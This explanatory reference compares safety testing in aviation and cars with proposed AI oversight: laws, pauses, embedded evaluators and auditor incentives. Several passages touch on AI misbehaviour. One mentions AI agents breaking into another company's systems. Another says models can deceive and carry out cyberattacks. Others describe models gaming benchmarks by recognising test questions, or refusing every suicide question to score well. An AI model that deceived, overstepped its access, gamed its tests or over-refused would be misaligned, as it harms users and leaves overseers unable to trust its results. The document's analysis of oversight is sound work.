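An aircraft maker cannot sell a new airliner until a regulator has certified its design. The maker pays for the test flights and engineering analysis, and to sell worldwide it has to satisfy both American and European regulators. The work is slow even for an updated version of an existing aircraft, such as the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing launched it in 2011, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it in March 2017.

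After a crash, government investigators look for the cause and publish their findings, so Airbus and Boeing can learn from each other's accidents. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help rivals cooperate: high trust, large shared gains from cooperating, large shared losses if nobody does, little to lose if a rival cheats, and little to gain by cheating. Accident investigation meets several of them. A crash can frighten passengers away from flying in general, and a company gives away few commercial secrets by explaining why a part failed. However, AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* mentions widespread delays in completing investigations.

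Commercial aviation has an excellent safety record. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the rate of fatal accidents was 60 percent lower in the decade to 2025 than in the decade before. The number of flights rose by 22 percent, so the number of fatal accidents roughly halved. The airline association IATA (2026) counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025.

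Boeing's figures omit the Air India crash of June 2025 because investigators had not yet assigned it to a category. Only one of the 242 people on board survived, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). Counting that crash would raise the decade's fatal accidents from 31 to 32, and the rate would have fallen by about 59 percent instead of 60.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from certification. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits new technology in each generation of aircraft, and pilot training and air traffic control have also improved. No comparable airlines fly uncertified jets, so nobody can measure certification's effect by comparison. But the record does show that companies can compete hard for decades, pay for slow and expensive testing, and still make their products much safer.

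### How a certified aircraft crashed twice

The 737 MAX shows how competition can weaken safety even when every rival follows the same rules. Airbus had begun selling the A320neo, a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing responded by putting new engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, because designing a new aircraft would have taken much longer.

The larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some situations. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could activate it by mistake.

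Boeing's own engineers noticed the danger. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, cites a December 2015 email in which an engineer questioned the use of a single sensor. In 2016 others raised concerns about the software activating repeatedly. The committee found that Boeing either dismissed these concerns or addressed them inadequately.

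Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without expensive simulator training. If regulators had required such training, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a contractual discount of at least $1 million per aircraft, or at least $200 million for 200 aircraft. Boeing removed references to MCAS from pilots' materials, so many pilots did not know the system existed.

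In October 2018 a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The same problem had occurred on the aircraft the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised it and told the crew which switches to use. The captain of that earlier flight did not record this in the maintenance log. In March 2019 another faulty sensor led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed all 157 people on board.

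The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, nearly a third of the 1,115 onboard deaths that Boeing counts for the whole industry from 2016 to 2025. By Boeing's figures, the MAX has had 0.27 fatal crashes that destroyed the aircraft per million flights, compared with 0.08 for the previous generation of 737s. Two crashes are too few for a precise rate, but they had essentially the same cause, so the higher rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

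The FAA had let Boeing employees carry out part of the certification on its behalf. Its own office for overseeing Boeing had only 47 employees, according to a World of Aviation article on a US Department of Transportation report. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. When it then reviewed the system, the draft report found no violation of its rules. The House committee concluded that the rules were flawed if an aircraft could comply with them and still crash twice within five months.

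The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, so it is not neutral, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's and the FAA's own records. The report names several causes besides rivalry. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure alongside faulty design assumptions and a culture of concealment. A company without competitors might also have made bad assumptions or tried to save money. The evidence shows at most that rivalry gave Boeing strong reasons to update an old design quickly and to resist a training requirement.

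In building the MAX, Boeing changed a plane that regulators already trusted, much as an AI developer adds tools to a model it has already tested. The FAA also relied on Boeing's staff for technical knowledge, as outside evaluators of AI often rely on developers. A testing rule that applies to all companies keeps any of them from openly skipping a test, but they can still gain by describing a change as too small to need one.

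Boeing did eventually pay heavily when regulators grounded the MAX, which the FAA kept out of service for 20 months. Boeing changed the software to use both sensors and recommended the simulator training it had tried to avoid. These changes came only after the deaths, but because the regulator could stop every flight, Boeing had to fix the aircraft before it could earn money from it again.

### Ford's attempt to sell safety

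In the autumn of 1955, the Ford Motor Company launched a large campaign to sell cars on safety. Its 1956 models had stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to absorb the force of a crash, and buyers could add seat belts and padding for $25. Many people in the industry later concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

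The sales figures do not support that conclusion. *Seat Belts* (Ronan 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6 percent in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956, while the share of General Motors (GM) stayed at 50.8 percent. Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5 percent, slightly less than the industry's 26.6 percent. The enthusiast site Mac's Motor City Garage also finds little evidence that the campaign cost Ford any sales.

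But a stable market share doesn't prove that safety attracted buyers either. Ford had barely restyled its cars that year, while Chevrolet, its main rival at GM, had changed its own considerably. The campaign may have prevented a loss, as some Ford officials believed, or it may have had no effect. The options buyers chose are better evidence. In a press release that Ronan quotes, Ford compared the safety options with earlier ones.

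| Option | First year offered | Share of buyers who ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety padding | 1956 models | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 models | 14% |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

By another count, the figure for seat belts was 11 percent. Even that was much more than Ford had expected. The company suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month, and it could not keep its dealers stocked.

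Still, at least six out of seven buyers did not order belts. Many wrongly believed they were safer if a crash threw them clear of the car. Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, examined 39 brands of belt in 1956 and found that two-thirds failed to meet minimum standards, including some that carmakers offered as options. Few buyers could have identified the bad ones by looking at them.

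Cost was a smaller obstacle than it seemed. A seat belt cost Ford about $5, so fitting five in every car it made would have cost $37.5 million a year. Fitting them in all of the roughly 6 million cars that American companies made in 1956 would have cost about $150 million. Ford estimated that belts in every vehicle could prevent 20,000 deaths a year. If that was right, each life saved would have cost about $7,600 in 1956 money once all cars on the road had belts. If only one person in seven had worn a belt, the cost per life saved would have been about $53,000, which would still have been good value.

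Ronan calculates that the ten-year delay in adopting belts caused 200,000 deaths, but this figure is much too high. It assumes that belts would have reached every car at once and that everyone would have worn them. In 1949 the carmaker Nash put belts in 40,000 cars, and a year later found that people had used only 1,000 of them.

Competition initially helped Ford's safety campaign spread. GM had said it would not provide seat belts, but by late autumn 1955 it offered them as an option. Early in 1956, however, Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales, and Ford returned to advertising style and power. Ronan also repeats an allegation by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader that GM executives pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes might put people off buying cars. Ronan relies on secondary accounts, so the allegation remains uncertain. If it is true, buyers lost a safety campaign because one company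 was powerful enough to discourage its rival, not because competition was excessive.

### The 1966 law and crash ratings

In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for all new cars, and from 1968 new cars had to have lap belts. Carmakers pay to meet the standards and certify that their own cars comply. Unlike drug makers, they do not have to wait for the government to approve each new model, but the government can test the cars and order recalls.

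American road deaths per mile driven have since fallen by more than three-quarters. The rate was already falling before 1966, and better roads and medical care also contributed. The US road safety regulator estimates that vehicle safety technology saved about 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The estimate includes improvements that companies made voluntarily. The benefit of seat belts also depended on other laws, because most people did not wear them until states began to require it in the 1980s.

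Since the late 1970s, the government has also published crash-test results, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurance industry organisation, later added its own tests. These ratings partly solve the problem Ford's customers had in 1956, because buyers can now see which cars protect their drivers better without understanding the engineering. They also let carmakers profit from making cars safer than the law requires.

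Safety ratings mainly improve what they measure. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned its highest rating in a driver's-side crash test. When it ran the same test on the passenger side, only one did well enough for the highest rating. Manufacturers had strengthened the side they expected the institute to test. AI developers could respond to published safety scores the same way, especially since they can train a model repeatedly on problems that resemble a known test.

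### Why testing survived, and where AI differs

| Condition | Drugs | Aircraft | Cars | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Often hidden among ordinary illnesses | Very visible | Visible, but spread over many crashes | Varies with the kind of harm |
| Traceable cause | Trials can establish it | Investigators usually find it | Crash research can establish it | Sometimes, if records exist |
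| Liability | Substantial | Substantial | Weak in the 1950s, stronger since | Few court decisions |
| Speed of change | Many years | Many years | New models yearly | New models every few months |
| Power to keep a product off the market | Before and after sale | Before and after sale | Mostly after sale, through recalls | Limited |

Visible harm was the main cause of these rules. Congress acted on drugs after deaths and birth defects, and Boeing redesigned MCAS after two crashes. Waiting for harm is a poor way to learn about AI if the first disaster is very large, and Askell and colleagues warn that it is especially dangerous when failures could be irreversible. Everyday AI failures are easy to notice, but misuse may not be, because a person who used a model to plan an attack would have strong reasons to hide it.

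Tracing a cause is easier when the product leaves a record. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the agents' written reasoning served as a flight recorder, which it can do only while people can still read it. Other harms would be hard to trace even with good records, such as Askell and colleagues' example of people losing trust in online information, which no victim could easily blame on one company.

Liability works best when a court can identify the victim and establish the cause of the harm. It was too weak to make Massengill careful, and American courts did not begin holding carmakers responsible for how well their cars protected people in a crash until the late 1960s. An AI company that breaks into another company's systems faces an obvious claimant, but a company whose model slightly raises the risk of a future catastrophe does not.

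AI differs from these industries most in how quickly new products appear. If a new AI model appeared every four months, a seven-year drug trial would outlast about 20 generations of models. AI testing therefore has to be much faster, or its results have to carry over from one model to the next. The 737 MAX shows the danger of carrying results over, because regulators may trust the old design too much and miss an important change.

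Keeping untested products off the market removes the reward for skipping a test. In the earlier budget example, the careless developer's lead would be worth much less if nobody could sell an unchecked system. Drug and aircraft regulators have this power over any company that wants to sell in their country, wherever it makes its products. AI companies can generally relocate easily, so Askell and colleagues warn that national regulation may lead countries to compete for them by weakening their rules. A country could still require AI systems to be tested before they are sold there, as it does with foreign aircraft. But it has much less control over a model that anyone can download, and none of these industries' rules prevent a company from using a dangerous product privately to build the next one.

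Costly testing can therefore survive competition if every rival has to do it, if someone outside the company can judge the result and block a sale, and if the product is still valuable when testing ends. Visible, traceable harm helps to keep the rules strong, and liability adds pressure where victims can prove their case. AI development meets these last two conditions only for some dangers and mostly fails to meet the first three. Governments could help meet two of those three by requiring the same tests of everyone and controlling access to their markets. Keeping a tested model valuable is harder, because rivals catch up within months and no patent protects an AI developer's lead the way one protects a drug.

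## Rules that make every developer pay for oversight

If every developer has to pay for tests, none falls behind by paying. A common rule achieves this only if it covers the rivals that matter, someone can check whether they follow it, and breaking it leaves a developer worse off than following it. By December 2026 the European Union and several American states had passed rules for the most capable AI models, but none of these rules limited the speed of development.

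### What a fine has to outweigh

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the incentive. A developer has finished a model. Testing it properly would cost $10 million and delay its release by two months, while releasing it immediately would bring in an extra $100 million of profit. Skipping the tests is therefore worth $110 million. If *G* is this gain and *q* is the chance that a regulator catches the developer, the fine *F* deters it only if

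*F* > *G* / *q*

With a 25 percent chance of detection, the fine must be more than $440 million.

If the rule exempts one rival, that rival would take another $60 million of profit from the developer during the two months of testing, so skipping the tests would be worth $170 million to the developer.

| Chance of detection | Smallest fine that deters, all rivals covered | Smallest fine that deters, one rival exempt |
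|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,100 million | $1,700 million |
| 25% | $440 million | $680 million |
| 50% | $220 million | $340 million |
| 100% | $110 million | $170 million |

Better inspection can replace very large fines. A regulator that can keep untested models off the market, as drug and aircraft regulators can with their products, needs even smaller fines. A developer that skips the tests then saves only their $10 million cost, because it can't profit from releasing early.

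The example assumes managers care only about expected profit. A company that values its reputation might comply without any fine, and one that expects a permanent lead might ignore a fine it would pay years later. A rule on speed also leaves developers a reason to cheat. Gan points out that when all developers slow down equally, their relative positions stay the same, so a developer that secretly speeds up still improves its odds of winning.

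### Laws in force and on the way

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers have to evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

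The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can test a model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so a dangerous model can reach the market before anyone outside the company has tested it.

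California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but lets them choose their own tests. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. According to Lawfare, the provisions of both laws depend on a developer having annual revenue of $500 million or more. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

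| Arrangement | Start | What developers have to do | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement since August 2026 | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce risks, report incidents | Can restrict or withdraw a model, but does not approve it first |
| California | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | No approval before release |
| New York | January 2027 | Similar to California | No approval before release |
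| Illinois | Audits from 2028 | Undergo an annual audit | No approval before release |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None |

Developers bear most of the cost under all these arrangements, although the EU pays for tests that the Commission runs itself. The maximum penalties differ greatly. If the developer in the example had annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU could fine it up to $600 million. With a 25 percent chance of detection, that fine would outweigh the gain from a violation if the rule covered every rival, but not if it exempted one. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not outweigh a gain of $110 million even if the state always caught the violation. The state laws therefore depend more on publicity and on how customers and courts use the information.

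The White House Accord covers only the six companies that signed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

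The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and method. Gan notes that the accord also doesn't require companies to publish the results. It does leave room for a law, since its text includes the words "it may make sense to codify these steps", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

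Trump signed an executive order in June asking developers to give the government a month of access to advanced models before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled, but that Democratic leaders have called for a bill and their party takes control of both chambers in January. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

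### Calls to slow down together

Laws that require tests don't stop developers from racing between tests. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four ways to get developers to pause when tests reveal dangerous abilities. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree with each other in advance on when to pause. In the third, they share one auditor and all pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The pauses of 2026 come closest to the first version, because each company decided for itself.

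The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* took up the idea in July 2026, and Amodei links to it in his September essay. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn a great deal from studying them for an extra year or two.

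He proposes three steps. First, companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

The second step may conflict with competition law, because rivals that agree to delay better products can look like a cartel. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. His model supports treating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from those on prices or output, but it does not show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

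In a June essay, Dario Amodei called for mandatory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, as the FAA can with aircraft. His November essay lists five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei presents these as a minimum and opposes a broad federal ban on stricter state laws.

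The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a developer finishes a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait keeps each model out of capability research for about a sixth of that time, while a 90-day wait prevents it from helping to build its immediate successor. The limit would give people more time to study each model, but the developer could still race with its older models and more chips. It is also hard for outsiders to check how a company uses a model in private.

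Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no incident triggered the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress is too slow. The company has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It plans to move another 100 employees to safety work, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*.

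This delay is longer than either of OpenAI's pauses, and Anthropic announced it while Google was still releasing new models. That is evidence that a leading company will sometimes hold back alone. But American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company can't repeat such a delay many times without losing its lead. Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors did not expect the delay to do serious damage.

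### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage while only the company's staff are using it. Testing the model alone also can't reveal the many risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo is itself an evaluator and benefits from demand for this work, but the break-in supports its argument.

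In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from the evaluator METR company laptops, office space and about as much access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legal advice and details of a model's design, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

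Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom than METR, which in October was the only evaluator at the highest of the company's three levels. Organisations at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval.

These terms are unusually generous, but a company can still withhold important evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed-up. Because METR has the right to object, readers can learn of such redactions, but they still can't judge the evidence for themselves.

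OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's part involves six people for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI describes it as fulfilling the White House Accord, which sets a lower standard, and a company that volunteers for oversight can choose which of its promises to measure itself against.

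Money can weaken an evaluator's independence too. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, so Accenture could lose far more than an audit fee by publishing a damaging report. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. This would remove the problem but limit the work to what donors can afford.

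### How payments can produce lax auditors

Governments could pay auditors themselves, but how they pay matters. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must use a private regulator licensed by the government. A strict regulator pays for good tools and staff and catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while a lax one saves that money and catches none.

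Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch doesn't keep companies safe for long, because it rewards catching unsafe companies but not deterring them. Companies can see how strict their regulator is, and they behave safely under a strict one. That regulator then has nobody to catch and can't recover its costs, so it becomes lax, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

Bova and colleagues propose a "vigilant" payment instead. Every regulator receives it, but the government takes it back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. The table shows a regulator's profit in their model when strictness costs 1 and the payment is 1.2.

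| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, strict | Bounty, lax | Vigilant payment, strict | Vigilant payment, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a strict regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the bottom row, which is the most important, a regulator offered a bounty does better by being lax. A larger bounty would not change this, because a strict regulator still catches nobody. A regulator offered a vigilant payment earns more by being strict.

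The payment has to exceed

(*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ) / (1 − *p*ₗ²)

where *r*ₗ and *r*ₕ are the profits of a lax and a strict regulator before any payment, and *p*ₗ is the lax regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. If that chance is zero, the payment only has to cover the extra cost of being strict, which is 1 in the example. If a lax regulator catches half of the unsafe companies, it often keeps its payment by luck, and the threshold rises to 1.33.

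As the top row shows, a lax regulator still keeps the full payment and saves the cost of tools when companies are safe regardless. Regulators then grow complacent, and unsafe behaviour can return. Bova and colleagues compare this to the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–8, which gave a false impression of safety as new risks appeared. They also warn that very generous payments and very high detection rates can slow companies down when the danger is small, although they would accept more slowing when a disaster would greatly harm outsiders.

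The scheme assumes that the government eventually discovers every unsafe company that a regulator missed. In a small extension made for this reference, the government discovers only a share *d* of those companies. If lax regulators catch nobody, the payment then has to exceed 1/*d*, so discovering a quarter of the missed companies raises the threshold from 1 to 4. For a danger that hasn't yet caused visible harm, *d* could be close to zero, and no realistic payment would keep auditors strict. The government therefore needs capable inspectors of its own to check the auditors' work, as Bova and colleagues also conclude.

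Their model assigns companies to regulators, so it leaves out another cause of lax oversight. Under the White House Accord, companies choose their own auditors and can avoid those with a reputation for being strict.

### Small companies and foreign rivals

Leading companies have an interest in rules that only they can afford. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that such rules let incumbents "close the club behind them", as Freedom Bunker puts it. Le Pogam also argues that Amodei does not say how to keep the regulator in check. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the race is dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it.

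Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. The $10 million of testing in the earlier example would use 0.05 percent of annual revenue at a company that takes in $20 billion, 2 percent at one that takes in $500 million, and 100 percent at one that takes in $10 million. Amodei responds that laws should exempt companies too small to build frontier models, as California's and New York's do. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether these exemptions spare them. A large customer, for example, might still ask its suppliers to meet the same standard.

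Exemptions can also leave out dangerous models, because later developers can match last year's best models cheaply. Epoch AI's estimates put the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, but put that of the DeepSeek model that matched it three months later well below. The European Commission can still designate such a model, but must first notice it. A rule based on what a model can do would close this gap, though someone would have to pay for at least a cheap first test of small companies' models.

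Competition from foreign rivals is the main political objection to slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Neither government seems likely to accept a limit that it thinks the other would ignore.

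But how much an American rule would hurt American developers depends on the size of their lead over Chinese ones. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a 90-day wait delayed American developers by its full length, it would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. The actual delay would be shorter because research continues with older models. But every new model triggers another wait, so the delays could add up over several generations. Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to China while it seeks an agreement. Keeping them would help protect the lead but might make China less willing to agree.

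Rules on products are easier to apply to foreign companies than rules on research. The EU can require the same tests of Chinese and American models before people use them in Europe, but it can't stop a foreign developer from using an untested model to build the next one.

### Too few auditors and predictable tests

Even a well-paid auditor may be unable to keep up. The security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects a team that small to spend most of its capacity reading. Reading 500 documents at half an hour each would take 250 hours, more than the 240 hours that six people work in a 40-hour week. Anthropic compares its arrangement with that of large banks, which have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with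 them.

An auditor can be useful without reading everything. One that checks a random 10 percent of a company's records has an 88 percent chance of seeing a fault that appears in 20 records, but only a 10 percent chance of seeing one that appears in a single record. Sampling therefore works well for repeated faults and poorly for rare ones, and only if the auditor chooses the sample. Auditors also need enough computing power, because a test run with too little can badly understate what a model can do. A law could require developers to supply that computing power along with access.

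Companies can also learn to pass a test without becoming safer. Business Standard gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It scores well on a test that counts refusals but may fail a person who needs sympathy and directions to help. If the test questions end up in the training data, a model can score well by recognising them. Anthropic's November paper on evaluation recommends new and varied questions, but regulators may prefer fixed ones because every company then faces the same test. Regulators could compromise by keeping the danger being tested the same and letting auditors write new questions each time.

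Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests starting from the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators try to confirm or refute in public. If a company claims that its monitors cover every use of a model, for instance, an evaluator can look for uses they miss. This approach is harder to turn into a routine than a checklist is, although a company could respond by claiming less. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence decisions. The White House Accord requires a board committee to make sure the company fixes the problems auditors find, but it doesn't require the company to delay a release until they are fixed.
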